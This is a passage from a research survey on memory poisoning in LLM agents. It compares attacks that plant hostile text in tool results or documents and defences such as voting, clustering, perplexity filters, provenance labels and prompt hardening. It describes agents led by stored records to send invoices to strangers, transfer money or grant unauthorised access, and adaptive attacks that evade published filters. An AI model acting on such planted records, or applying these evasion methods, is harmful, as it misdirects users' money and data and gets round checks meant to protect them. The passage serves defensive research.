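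Results for the same attack can differ greatly between papers. MINJA succeeded in 3% of Wang and colleagues' tests of a personal assistant with Mem0, but in 40% to 53% of Zang and colleagues' tests with Mem0, which used different tasks and a version of MINJA adapted to arrive through outside content. Torres and colleagues found that assistants stored about 98% of their GhostWriter messages. Zang and colleagues measured a write rate of 42% for GhostWriter, but they used different memory systems and counted only records that preserved the attacker's aim. A newer paper's low rate for an older attack may partly reflect how well the adaptation suits that attack.

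### One planted text over many tasks

Most tests of memory poisoning cover one later session. MemoryDojo tests an agent over a series of sessions, during which its memory keeps changing. Its 155 trajectories each contain 3 to 60 tasks, with one task per session. In 93 of them, the agent does one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or Slack messages). Another 31 mix all four kinds, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series after a long history of harmless conversations. In each trajectory, Yang and colleagues add a hostile text to a single tool result, normally in the first task. The attack's goal might be to make the agent send a particular email, transfer $10 to an account or recommend a certain hotel.

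They report two measures of harm: the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the share of runs in which this happens at least once.

The researchers first used simple hostile texts, then texts that a stronger model had revised for each memory system after trials in a separate simulated environment. The table shows the results before and after this tuning for the 93 trajectories involving one kind of work. GPT-5.6 Luna ran both the agent and the memory writer.

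| Memory system | Written | Later tasks that retrieve it | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% → 97.9% | 89.8% → 93.4% | 21.0% → 44.0% | 45.7% → 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% → 100% | 33.4% → 30.6% | 7.8% → 9.3% | 24.7% → 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% → 95.7% | 64.9% → 72.2% | 15.3% → 46.3% | 16.7% → 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% → 77.4% | 56.7% → 71.7% | 7.9% → 21.0% | 14.5% → 39.8% |
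| Memora | 97.9% → 98.9% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 20.4% → 29.8% | 38.7% → 66.7% |

(The retrieval column counts all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never wrote the text, so it is not quite the rate $r$ defined above.)

Four of the systems stored the hostile text almost every time, yet the share of runs affected before tuning ranged from 17% to 46%. Much of this variation comes from retrieval. Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, keeps the original session but returns only the short facts it extracted. In one banking run the researchers examined, the stored session contained the hostile text word for word, but the returned facts left it out. A-MEM searches notes that still hold much of the session's text. Memora can bring the text in indirectly, when a harmless fact matches the request and the system follows that fact's link to the poisoned session. Keeping the original words helps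 an investigator trace a false record, but it also gives the hostile text another way back into the context.

Tuning improved different stages in different systems. With Mem0, more of the planted text survived being written to memory. With Letta, the write rate fell slightly and retrieval rose a little, but the agent obeyed the text in 64% of the tasks where it was retrieved, up from 24%.

The tuned texts also made some attacks harder to notice at first. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the text in 4% of runs during the session where it arrived, down from 23%, although more runs were affected later. With Mem0, the same-session share fell from 21% to 10%.

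These results depend on the combination of model and memory system. The researchers reused the texts they had tuned against Luna on three other models. With GPT-5.4 mini, Graphiti retrieved the text in 38% of later tasks, but the agent obeyed it in only 0.3%. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta retrieved it every time and the agent obeyed it in 15%. Mem0's filtering also varied by model, and with two of the models Mem0 stored the tuned text in over 90% of runs. The systems also return different amounts of text (A-MEM up to five notes, Mem0 up to 20 facts), so the table compares complete products and can't isolate the effect of any one design choice.

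### Persistence and propagation

A planted text can affect a later task in two ways, which Yang and colleagues call persistence and propagation. In persistence, the system retrieves an entry that the poisoned session originally wrote. In propagation, it retrieves an entry that a later session created or rewrote and that now also carries the hostile content.

Suppose the assistant forwards one month's invoices to the stranger. The memory system stores that session like any other, creating a second record that describes invoices going to this address. The next month's search may return both records. The second is true in that the assistant did send the invoices there.

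Averaged over the five systems, 28% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content before tuning got at least some of it through propagation. After tuning, the average was 50%, and in A-MEM it was 63%. Sessions that retrieved only propagated copies remained a minority in every system, and the original was usually retrieved too.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned records together may make the instruction look like an established practice, so that the agent obeys it more often. The correlation fits, but the cause could also run the other way, because an agent that obeys a text more often will produce more sessions in which it did so, and the system will store them. Both probably happen, and each would reinforce the other. Either way, deleting the original record may leave working copies behind.

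### Competition from honest memories

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA, whose original tests began with few or no honest records in memory. They again tried to make a health-records agent answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. With an empty memory and three records retrieved per request, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six honest records, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%.

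The attack regained some of its effectiveness when the system retrieved ten records instead of three. Its success rate rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama, because the longer list had room for the poisoned records as well as the legitimate ones.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would make the attack very difficult. That goes further than their evidence, which comes from one pair of patients, one question, two small models and a search based on spelling similarity. The argument also assumes that every record competes with the planted one for retrieval, whereas millions of unrelated documents did little to stop PoisonedRAG. Most of the protection in their test probably came from the two records about the same patient, and records about other patients may add little. Since the researchers added all six records at once, their test can't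 separate the two effects.

MemoryDojo is a broader test. For the last 31 trajectories, Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 LongMemEval sessions before the agent began its tasks. The table compares these trajectories with runs of the same mixed tasks that started with an empty memory. Both used tuned texts.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieve it: empty → filled | Runs affected: empty → filled |
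|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 25.0% → 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 60.5% → 45.2% |

The history barely affected whether the systems saved the hostile text to memory. It made retrieval much less likely, and with Letta the attack stopped working altogether. When the store starts out empty, the text easily gets into the block of core memory that Letta always keeps in the context. Yang and colleagues think that existing memories may change what Letta promotes to this block and how it summarises new material. This fits their finding that the share of affected Letta runs fell from 51% to 12%, the largest drop of any system, when they inserted the text halfway through a single-domain run instead of at the start. If they are right, an assistant with a design like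 Letta's would be most at risk in a new user's first few sessions.

Memora's 45% result shows that 50 sessions of genuine history are not a dependable defence. But LongMemEval's conversations are mostly unrelated to the agent's banking and Slack tasks, so most of these records, like those about other patients, were weak competitors to the planted one. A history full of genuine payment instructions might protect the user better, or it might make the false one look more ordinary.

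The systems Zang and colleagues attacked did hold relevant honest records, including the correct answers to the targeted questions. When the store grew from 100 to 3,000 records, the retrieval rate fell from 99% to 77% in the worst case for the attacker, but the whole attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of attempts. Retrieving only one record had a larger effect, cutting success to between 34% and 39%. Honest text can also make a hostile item less likely to be written to memory in the first place. When the hostile item was one of ten results from a tool instead of the only one, the write rate fell from at least 75% to at most 61%.

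A trigger avoids much of this competition. MemPoison's single record was still the top result in more than 95% of triggered searches of a memory with 7,000 honest records, because hardly any other record resembles a request that contains the trigger. *MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker hides invented examples of successful past work in a file such as a README (the introductory notes that come with software). An agent that reads the file may store the examples as its own experience and imitate them whenever it gets a similar task. These records have to compete with real experience, but they can do so in every search for that kind of task.

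Even a store of 3,000 memories may hold only one genuine payment instruction, or none, so the false invoice record might face little competition for retrieval.

### Few tasks affected, many runs affected

With Memora and a filled memory, the agent obeyed the hostile text in 5.3% of later tasks (about 138 of 2,596), but it did so at least once in 45% of runs (56 of 124). The runs covered 31 trajectories, each tested with four different attacker goals, and each run had about 21 later tasks.

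A small chance per task adds up over a long series. If each later task had an independent chance $p$ of being affected, a run with $n$ later tasks would be affected at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^{n}$. For $p=0.053$ and $n=21$, that is about 68%. Many runs are much shorter, and using their actual lengths gives about 59%. The measured share was lower still, at 45%, because a run with one affected task was more likely to have others.

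In Letta, by contrast, the planted text affected few runs but many tasks in each. In the runs with one kind of work, before tuning, it affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of runs, or about seven tasks per affected run. Graphiti had half as many affected tasks but more affected runs, with two or three tasks in each. Letta's core memory probably explains the difference, because text that gets into it is present for every task, while text that doesn't is rarely seen again. In the runs with mixed tasks, the share of affected tasks in Letta stayed at around 15% more than 30 sessions after the poisoning, while the effect faded in the other four systems.

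The more useful measure depends on the harm. A planted brand preference does damage gradually, so the share of tasks describes it well. In the invoice example, the assistant needs to obey only once for the stranger to receive a month's invoices, so the share of runs is more useful. That share would probably be higher for an assistant that handles hundreds of tasks than for one tested on 21.

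## Defences designed for document collections and the assumptions they make

A single successful planted record can send a month's invoices to a stranger, so a defence must stop nearly every attempt. Researchers have built many defences against corpus poisoning. Some screen texts before the model reads them, some limit how much any one text can affect the answer, and others find the planted text after a user complains. All of them rely on properties of document collections that a store of conversations may lack.

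### Filtering texts and changing the search

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish scores much higher than ordinary prose, so a filter that discards any text above a threshold catches attacks that tune strings of tokens. In one test from their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter missed none of Phantom's texts and 4% of AgentPoison's, but 96% of PoisonedRAG's, which are fluent because a language model wrote them.

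Another defence has a model paraphrase the user's question before the search, so that a planted copy of the question no longer matches it exactly. But paraphrasing keeps the meaning, which embeddings largely follow, so the search can still find the planted text. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests of PoisonedRAG, the attack still succeeded for 79% to 93% of questions after paraphrasing. *UniC-RAG* (2025) also reports high success rates after paraphrasing, for an attack on many questions at once.

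Zou and colleagues tried removing exact duplicates by comparing a hash of every text. This did not change PoisonedRAG's success rates, because the language model that wrote the planted texts had worded each one differently.

Retrieving more passages dilutes the poisoned ones, but PoisonedRAG often still succeeded, and the UniC-RAG attack stayed effective with 30 to 50 passages. Adding texts that state the correct answer works better, but the defender must already know that answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that adding such texts cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1%.

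### TrustRAG: clustering the passages

Planted passages for one question tend to resemble each other because the same process generated them. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance in the first of its two stages. It clusters the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. A single planted passage has no others to resemble, so the system also compares the wording within each group and keeps a group that seems to mix genuine and planted text.

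In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question and compares this with the remaining passages. It discards passages that conflict with the rest, then answers from whichever source seems more reliable. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions when Llama 3.1 8B answers the questions. A poison rate of 20% means one planted passage per question.

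| Poison rate | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering is weakest against a single planted passage, where most of the protection comes from the model's own knowledge.

### RAGForensics: tracing a wrong answer

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that looks for the texts responsible for an attack after it has succeeded. It starts when a user reports a wrong answer. It repeats the search and uses a model to check whether each retrieved text pushes towards the reported answer, whether or not that answer is true. It removes the texts that do and searches again until it has found k texts that pass this check.

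Across three attacks and three collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of legitimate ones. It missed at most 4.7% of planted texts in two further attacks designed to evade it, one that added a sentence claiming that the text supports the correct answer and one that inserted the correct answer itself. The system can't trace attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and it runs only after somebody notices an error.

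### RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that works without identifying the planted passage. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the others.

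For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. For short free-text answers, it counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the keywords that appear in enough of them, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages. A planted passage therefore can't gain influence by repeating a keyword. For longer texts, the system can instead add up the next-token probabilities from the separate runs.

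This design allows a mathematical guarantee, or certificate. Suppose the search returns $k$ passages and the attacker can plant at most $k'$ of them. The planted passages push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones, which leaves $k-k'$. Let $v_1$ be the number of votes for the leading answer among these honest passages, and $v_2$ the number for the runner-up. The leading answer is certain to win if

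$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

because the attacker can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up. This holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and writes the best possible poison. But it guarantees only that the attacker can't change the winner, which is wrong if most honest passages are wrong.

If a user asks how long customers have to pay, and one of the five retrieved passages is planted, then $k=5$ and $k'=1$. The result depends on what the other four passages contain, because a passage that doesn't address the question adds no vote.

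| Votes from the four honest passages | Lead | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Three for 30 days, one with no answer | 3 | Yes, since 3 > 1 |
| Two for 30 days, one for 60 days (an old rule), one with no answer | 1 | No, the planted passage can force a tie |
| One for 30 days, three with no answer | 1 | No, the planted passage can force a tie |

Xiang and colleagues state the general condition that useful benign passages must outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, they point out, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

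With ten passages, one of them planted, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions on two 7-billion-parameter models. Against actual attacks, which are weaker than the worst case, it cut the attack success rate from a range of 37% to 100% to at most 15%. The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are planted. When Zhou and colleagues compared RobustRAG with TrustRAG, PoisonedRAG succeeded against RobustRAG on 27% of Natural Questions targets with one planted passage and on 83% at a poison rate of 100%. *PRA-RAG* (2026) instead guarantees an upper limit on how far poison can shift the meaning of the combined passages.

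### Tests with attackers who adapt

Unlike a certificate, which covers every attack within its limits, a filter's test results cover only the attacks tested. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGuard, remained highly effective when GPT-4 or human annotators reworded the planted texts. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) rebuilt RAGuard and tested a simpler change to the attack, deleting the copied question at the start of each PoisonedRAG passage. The search still returned 93% of the passages, and the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

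Many published results may depend on this detail. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts containing the question, and 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of honest texts removed) for the recommended settings. The deletion affected TrustRAG's released software much less, and it still removed 98% of the planted passages when it examined ten at a time. But when Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical passages to a normal length with shuffled words, their version of TrustRAG's first stage missed 83% of them, up from 0%.

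Combining defences doesn't necessarily help when the attacker adapts. Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG, which screens each document, ranks the results by trustworthiness, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. They then changed the attack by removing the copy of the target question from each planted document and adding a plausible title. All 500 documents passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

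Some filters remain partly useful. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter that looks for passages receiving an unusual share of the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input matters. Attacks tuned to evade it succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most.

### The case for using these defences on memory

A developer might argue that these defences will also protect conversational memory, because:

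1. planted records are a minority of what the search returns;
2. honest records are independent of each other and agree;
3. planted records look abnormal;
4. somebody can check the store before the assistant uses it.

Voting works only if poisoned records are a minority and the legitimate records agree. Perplexity filters and clustering work only if poisoned records look abnormal, and screening requires a chance to check the store. Researchers have tested perplexity filters and paraphrasing on memory. The tests of RobustRAG, TrustRAG and RAGForensics all used documents, so applying their results to memory requires some inference.

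### Is the poison a minority?

Even in document collections, a defence can fail when only a minority of the retrieved passages are planted. Mohanty and colleagues expected their voting and ranking layers to work until half the retrieved passages were planted, but in experiments the limit was 21% on one collection, 25% on another and 56% on a third. If a system retrieves five passages, a single planted one makes up 20%, just under the lowest of these limits.

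In memory, the minority of false records can also grow through propagation, which MemoryDojo measured experimentally. If the invoice assistant starts with one genuine payment instruction and one false one, and follows the false one for three months, four records will point to the stranger's address and one to the right place. It is an inference that the correct address would then lose the vote, but a safe one, because RobustRAG's guarantee already fails with one false record against one genuine record.

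### Are honest records independent, and do they agree?

Different people probably checked the company documents that repeat the 30-day rule. In conversational memory, a single remark by the user can produce a summary, an extracted fact and a linked note. A vote would count these as three independent sources, although a misunderstanding in the first could be repeated in the others. Conversely, a system like Mem0 tries to consolidate memories into one record per fact, so something the user has said ten times may get only one vote.

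Using several models doesn't make the evidence independent. When Mohanty and colleagues filled the context with poisoned text, their three models agreed 96% of the time and the attack succeeded in nearly 99% of cases. Torres and colleagues raise a related objection to A-MemGuard, a defence for agents that looks for consensus among chains of reasoning. They point out that a store of plain facts has no chains to compare.

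Genuine records also disagree when facts change. If four old records place the user in Leeds and a recent one places them in Bristol, a vote returns Leeds by four to one. A model that reads all five with their dates can usually work out the right answer, but RobustRAG processes each record separately. Xiang and colleagues deliberately ignore timestamps because an attacker could forge them, which is sensible for web pages but would make a memory system favour outdated facts. They also leave questions that require combining several passages to future work, and users often ask such questions about their own history. These problems follow from how the systems work, but how much they matter in practice is unknown.

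### Does the poison look abnormal?

This premise has the most direct evidence against it. Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of each record before it entered memory and discarded records above a threshold.

| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison succeeds | MemPoison succeeds | Accuracy on ordinary questions (MemPoison test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 39% | 88% | 86% |
| 150 | 17% | 87% | 85% |
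| 100 | 0% | 66% | 78% |
| 75 | 0% | 40% | 71% |

The strictest filter stopped AgentPoison completely but let through 40% of MemPoison attacks. It also discarded enough legitimate records to reduce accuracy by 15 points. Paraphrasing both the records and the later questions also stopped AgentPoison, but MemPoison still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. Zang and colleagues likewise found that perplexity filtering had little effect on PipePoison.

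A filter would probably do even worse against the false invoice claim than against MemPoison. The claim lacks MemPoison's tuned trigger, which gives a filter something to detect, and the memory writer puts it in the same plain style as every legitimate record.

Clustering could be harmful in conversational memory. TrustRAG treats a group of very similar passages as suspicious, but a user's monthly invoices also form such a group. The system might remove those legitimate records and keep the one planted record that differs. This is an inference from TrustRAG's design, weakly supported by Kumar and Sahaym's tests. On a collection of financial texts, TrustRAG's first stage removed 67% of the legitimate passages, perhaps because they resembled each other.

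### Can somebody check the store first?

An operator can screen a fixed collection once, before anyone searches it. But a memory store changes after every session, or even every exchange, and consolidation can rewrite records that have already passed a check, so screening has to continue for as long as the assistant is in use. This is possible because every record goes through the memory writer, and one person's store is small enough for that person to read.

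Finding something to check a record against is harder. TrustRAG's second stage uses the model's own knowledge, and its results suggest that this works less well when the model knows less. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions and 38% of those from HotpotQA. With TrustRAG and one planted passage, the attack succeeded 9% of the time on Natural Questions and 18% on HotpotQA. Two collections are too few to establish a trend, but a model has no prior knowledge against which to check a record of where a particular user wants invoices sent.

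RAGForensics can examine the store after a failure, and it might find copies of the false record as well as the original, since they all support the same answer. But the user would have to notice the misdirected invoices first. RAGForensics also assumes the user's report is correct, so if a user mistakenly reports a correct answer as wrong, it will flag the legitimate records that support it.

### An allergy mentioned once

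In March, a user mentions that they are severely allergic to penicillin. In June, the assistant summarises a web page, and the memory writer stores a false record from it that says "The user can take penicillin safely." In September, the user asks which antibiotics to discuss with a doctor before a trip. The search returns the allergy record, the false record, and three others that don't mention penicillin.

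If one memory entry records the user's statement and another records a false claim, a vote between them ties one to one. RobustRAG gives no certificate in this case, because the true answer leads by only 1 among the honest entries and the lead has to be greater than 1. If a later summary repeats the false claim, a majority vote goes two to one against the user's true statement and discards it. RobustRAG's keyword method doesn't settle the original tie either. By default, a keyword has to appear in at least 20% of the answers or in three answers, whichever is fewer, so both claims pass and the model still has to choose between them.

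The other defences do no better, because both records are short, ordinary sentences, a single false record forms no cluster, and the model has no other information about this user's allergies. RAGForensics would start only after a complaint, which might come after an allergic reaction. A rule that always favours the older record would also be wrong, because a doctor might really have retested the user and ruled out the allergy. Voting can't be reliable when only one record supports the truth. That is clear without an experiment, but experiments could show how often users' important facts depend on a single record.

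Voting still helps with a public fact recorded in many sessions. Suppose that in eight separate sessions the assistant looked up the user's train to London and recorded that it leaves from Bristol Temple Meads. A planted record names another station. If the search returns four of the honest records and the planted one, the honest lead is 4 and the certificate holds. It would hold even with two planted records among the five, since the three honest votes would lead by 3. The system must keep the eight records separate, because merging them would leave only one record of the station, as with the allergy.

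A defender of voting can reply that a tie is useful because it shows that the assistant should not trust either record yet. The assistant can then consult an outside source, such as the current timetable for the train. For the allergy, it might use a medical record or the original conversation, if it has access to them.

The assistant can also ask the user, who is usually the best source on their own allergies and invoices. It has to show both claims and explain what depends on the answer, because in Rehberger's demonstration, Gemini treated an unrelated "yes" as consent. Frequent questions would annoy users, and an attacker could trigger them by planting contradictions. While it waits for an answer, the assistant can take the safer course by assuming the allergy is real and not sending the invoices.

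These replies work only if the assistant detects the conflict. If a memory writer like Mem0's had deleted the contradicted allergy record in June, the September search would return only the false one, and the assistant would have no conflicting record to count in a vote and no reason to ask.

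## Provenance and trust: defences designed for memory

In the penicillin example, one record came from the user and the other from a web page. If the memory system stored the source of each record, the assistant could prefer the user's statement without counting how many records support each claim. Several defences from 2026 try to preserve this source information. Others look for planted text, either before the assistant stores anything or among the records that a search returns.

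### Provenance, trustworthiness and truth

Provenance concerns where a record came from. Trustworthiness is how far people can rely on that source for a given subject, and truth is whether the record matches the facts. These can come apart:

| Record | Origin known? | Source reliable on this? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types their own account number and swaps two digits | Yes | Yes | No |
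| A stranger's email gives the correct date of a bank holiday | Yes | No | Yes |
| An old record with no source correctly lists the user as vegetarian | No | Unknown | Yes |

An assistant that acts on its memory also needs to account for what a source has the authority to decide. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free but not that the user intends to book it. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write in *PerMIT* that trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". Even a perfect defence of this kind would stop the stranger's email from redirecting the invoices but would not catch the user's mistyped account number.

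### How consolidation loses the source

In the earlier example of the supplier's web page, the page's text enters the transcript labelled as tool output, but the memory writer stores only "The user wants invoices sent to this address." It would have stored the same sentence if the user had typed the request. Without the transcript or a separate note of the source, nobody can tell the two records apart.

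Zhan and colleagues measured how often this happens with 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the same claim comes once from the user and once from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven memory-writing prompts, most adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some unauthorised claims were stored as records that looked like the user's own facts, preferences or instructions. The exception, a Mem0 prompt on GPT-5.5, stored none of the unauthorised claims.

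On average, the writers left out 74% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8% with their limits intact and recorded the other 18% with more authority than their source had. The writers therefore usually lost the source of the claims they kept. The share of claims that gained authority was 22% with a neutral prompt and 56% when the researchers required the writer to keep the claim. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement by the user cut the share to 10%, and the writer still kept as many claims.

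Consolidation can also make uncertain claims sound certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave memory systems a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Mem0 and LangMem turned it into a confident statement in every test, while a store that kept each turn word for word never did. In tests with 12 invented people, Zep never recorded a claim hedged with "probably" as a flat fact. But it dropped who had made a claim in all 12 cases and recorded rumours as facts in 11.

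The lost wording matters because it affected decisions more than the source did. Kwon tested an agent that grants or denies access requests. When its memory stated without qualification that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted every request that this false clearance covered. Attributing the claim to a user changed the result for only one model. Adding "probably" stopped the two Claude models from granting any of these requests and the other models from granting some of them. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. These are small, constructed tests, but the agent also granted access wrongly when there was no attacker. When Alice had been promoted but then lost the role in a session that the memory system never processed, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

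Ordinary software can lose provenance too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a consolidation stage that rebuilt each merged record's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a count of how many sources supported the record and a tag that another team relied on. The developers now run an automatic test that checks whether these fields survive.

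### Before writing: prompts, markers and scanners

The simplest defence is to instruct the assistant, in its prompt, not to save memories in response to anything in a document. Pulipaka and colleagues tested two versions of this defence, called prompt hardening. They wrote one by hand and produced the other with GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly revises the prompt after seeing which attacks succeed. They also tested spotlighting, which puts markers around outside text and tells the model never to form memories from anything between them.

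The table shows how often the assistant writes false preferences to memory when it manages that memory itself. In each pair, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for an adaptive attack, which the researchers developed knowing the defended prompt.

| Model | No defence | Handwritten hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Handwritten hardening and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
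| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

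Optimised hardening looked nearly perfect until the attacker adapted. The write rate on Kimi K2.6 then rose from 6.2% to 64.6% overall, and from 2.5% to 37.5% for planted agent actions. No defence was best for every model. Spotlighting held up well on Kimi but barely helped DeepSeek, where optimised hardening did better, so a developer who changes the model behind an assistant would have to test the defence again. In some tests the adaptive attack did worse than the original, but a real attacker could use whichever works better, so developers would need to plan for the higher of the two rates.

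Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to detect attacks by having a separate model scan documents and mark planted text for removal. The best scanner scored above 0.96 for locating this text. They trained activation probes as well, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, and these learned to tell poisoned documents from clean ones with as few as 125 training examples. Given one of each, the probes would rank the poisoned document as more suspicious over 95% of the time. A probe needs access to the model's internals and doesn't transfer directly to another model. Accuracy fell to about chance with a simple alignment of the two models' activations, but a better alignment raised it to between 74% and 85%.

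These detectors look for attempts to make the assistant save something, which a false statement may not contain. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection filters on MPBench and separated attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as a command or heavy repetition, from attacks without one.

| Filter | Detected, with a pattern | Detected, without a pattern | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
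| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

One of their examples is a network guide that describes re-entering Wi-Fi credentials at a certain web address as standard procedure. A genuine guide could contain the same sentence with a different address. To catch the false one, a filter would need information that isn't in the text, either the company's real procedure or who has the right to set it. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for these texts to 46.7%, but it flagged more harmless texts (5.3%) and caught slightly fewer of the obvious attacks. Adapting PromptArmor, which runs on a 70-billion-parameter model, didn't help. Dash and colleagues conclude that defences have to act where the system writes to memory, and check what the agent is authorised to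 store.

### In the store: labels that limit what a record can do

A label can record a claim's source separately from the claim itself. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim and a later task that depended on it, and varied what came with the claim. A good defence should lower the values in the first column of the table without lowering those in the second.

| What the model received | Took the action without authority | Took the same action with authority |
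|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the label of the least trusted source in the session | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

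The general warning and the blanket label made the models do less of everything. Only the correct labels led them to distinguish authorised records from unauthorised ones.

The researchers had assigned those labels themselves, so they then tested a system that had to produce its own. A model picks the message that best supports each new record, and a program converts that message's role (user, assistant or tool) into a label. Without labels, the system took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases, or 16.9%. With labels, it never took the unauthorised action, and its success rate on authorised tasks stayed at 40%. That rate is low partly because the memory writer kept only 256 of the 350 authorised claims. In at least 116 cases, though, the claim was in memory and the system still failed to complete the task.

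Kwon's results seem less encouraging. A note that a record was "unverified" cut wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But unlike Zhan and colleagues' labels, this note doesn't specify what the record may be used for. Kwon also found that models accepted a false claim just as readily when its text cited an official "system of record". The software therefore has to set the label in a separate field, because an attacker can write anything in the record itself.

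Labels of this sort work only if nobody forges them and the model follows them. Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the messages' roles, and *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), another defence based on metadata, assumes that nobody forges the metadata. GPT-5.4 mini still took a third of the unauthorised actions when the claim was correctly labelled but the text didn't state its source. A program that blocks unauthorised actions would be more dependable than a model that reads a label and decides whether to act.

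*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a program that checks the origin of each argument, such as the recipient of an email, before the assistant uses a tool. Consolidation may keep information but must never give it more authority than its source had. The assistant could still mention a stranger's address from memory in conversation, but it couldn't send invoices there based on that record.

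#### Signatures and ancestry

Digital signatures can show who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it since. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, explain why signatures aren't enough to protect memory. When the assistant summarises the stranger's email, it writes the false record itself, so the record gets a valid signature from a trusted component.

MemLineage therefore also keeps a graph of which earlier records influenced each new one, and weights each link by the strength of that influence. A record counts as untrusted if a chain of links, all weighted above a threshold $\tau$, connects it to outside content. The assistant can still recall the record, but the system blocks any sensitive action that depends on it.

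The threshold is hard to set because influence becomes harder to detect as the system rewrites a claim. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker. The fifth link then has a weight of

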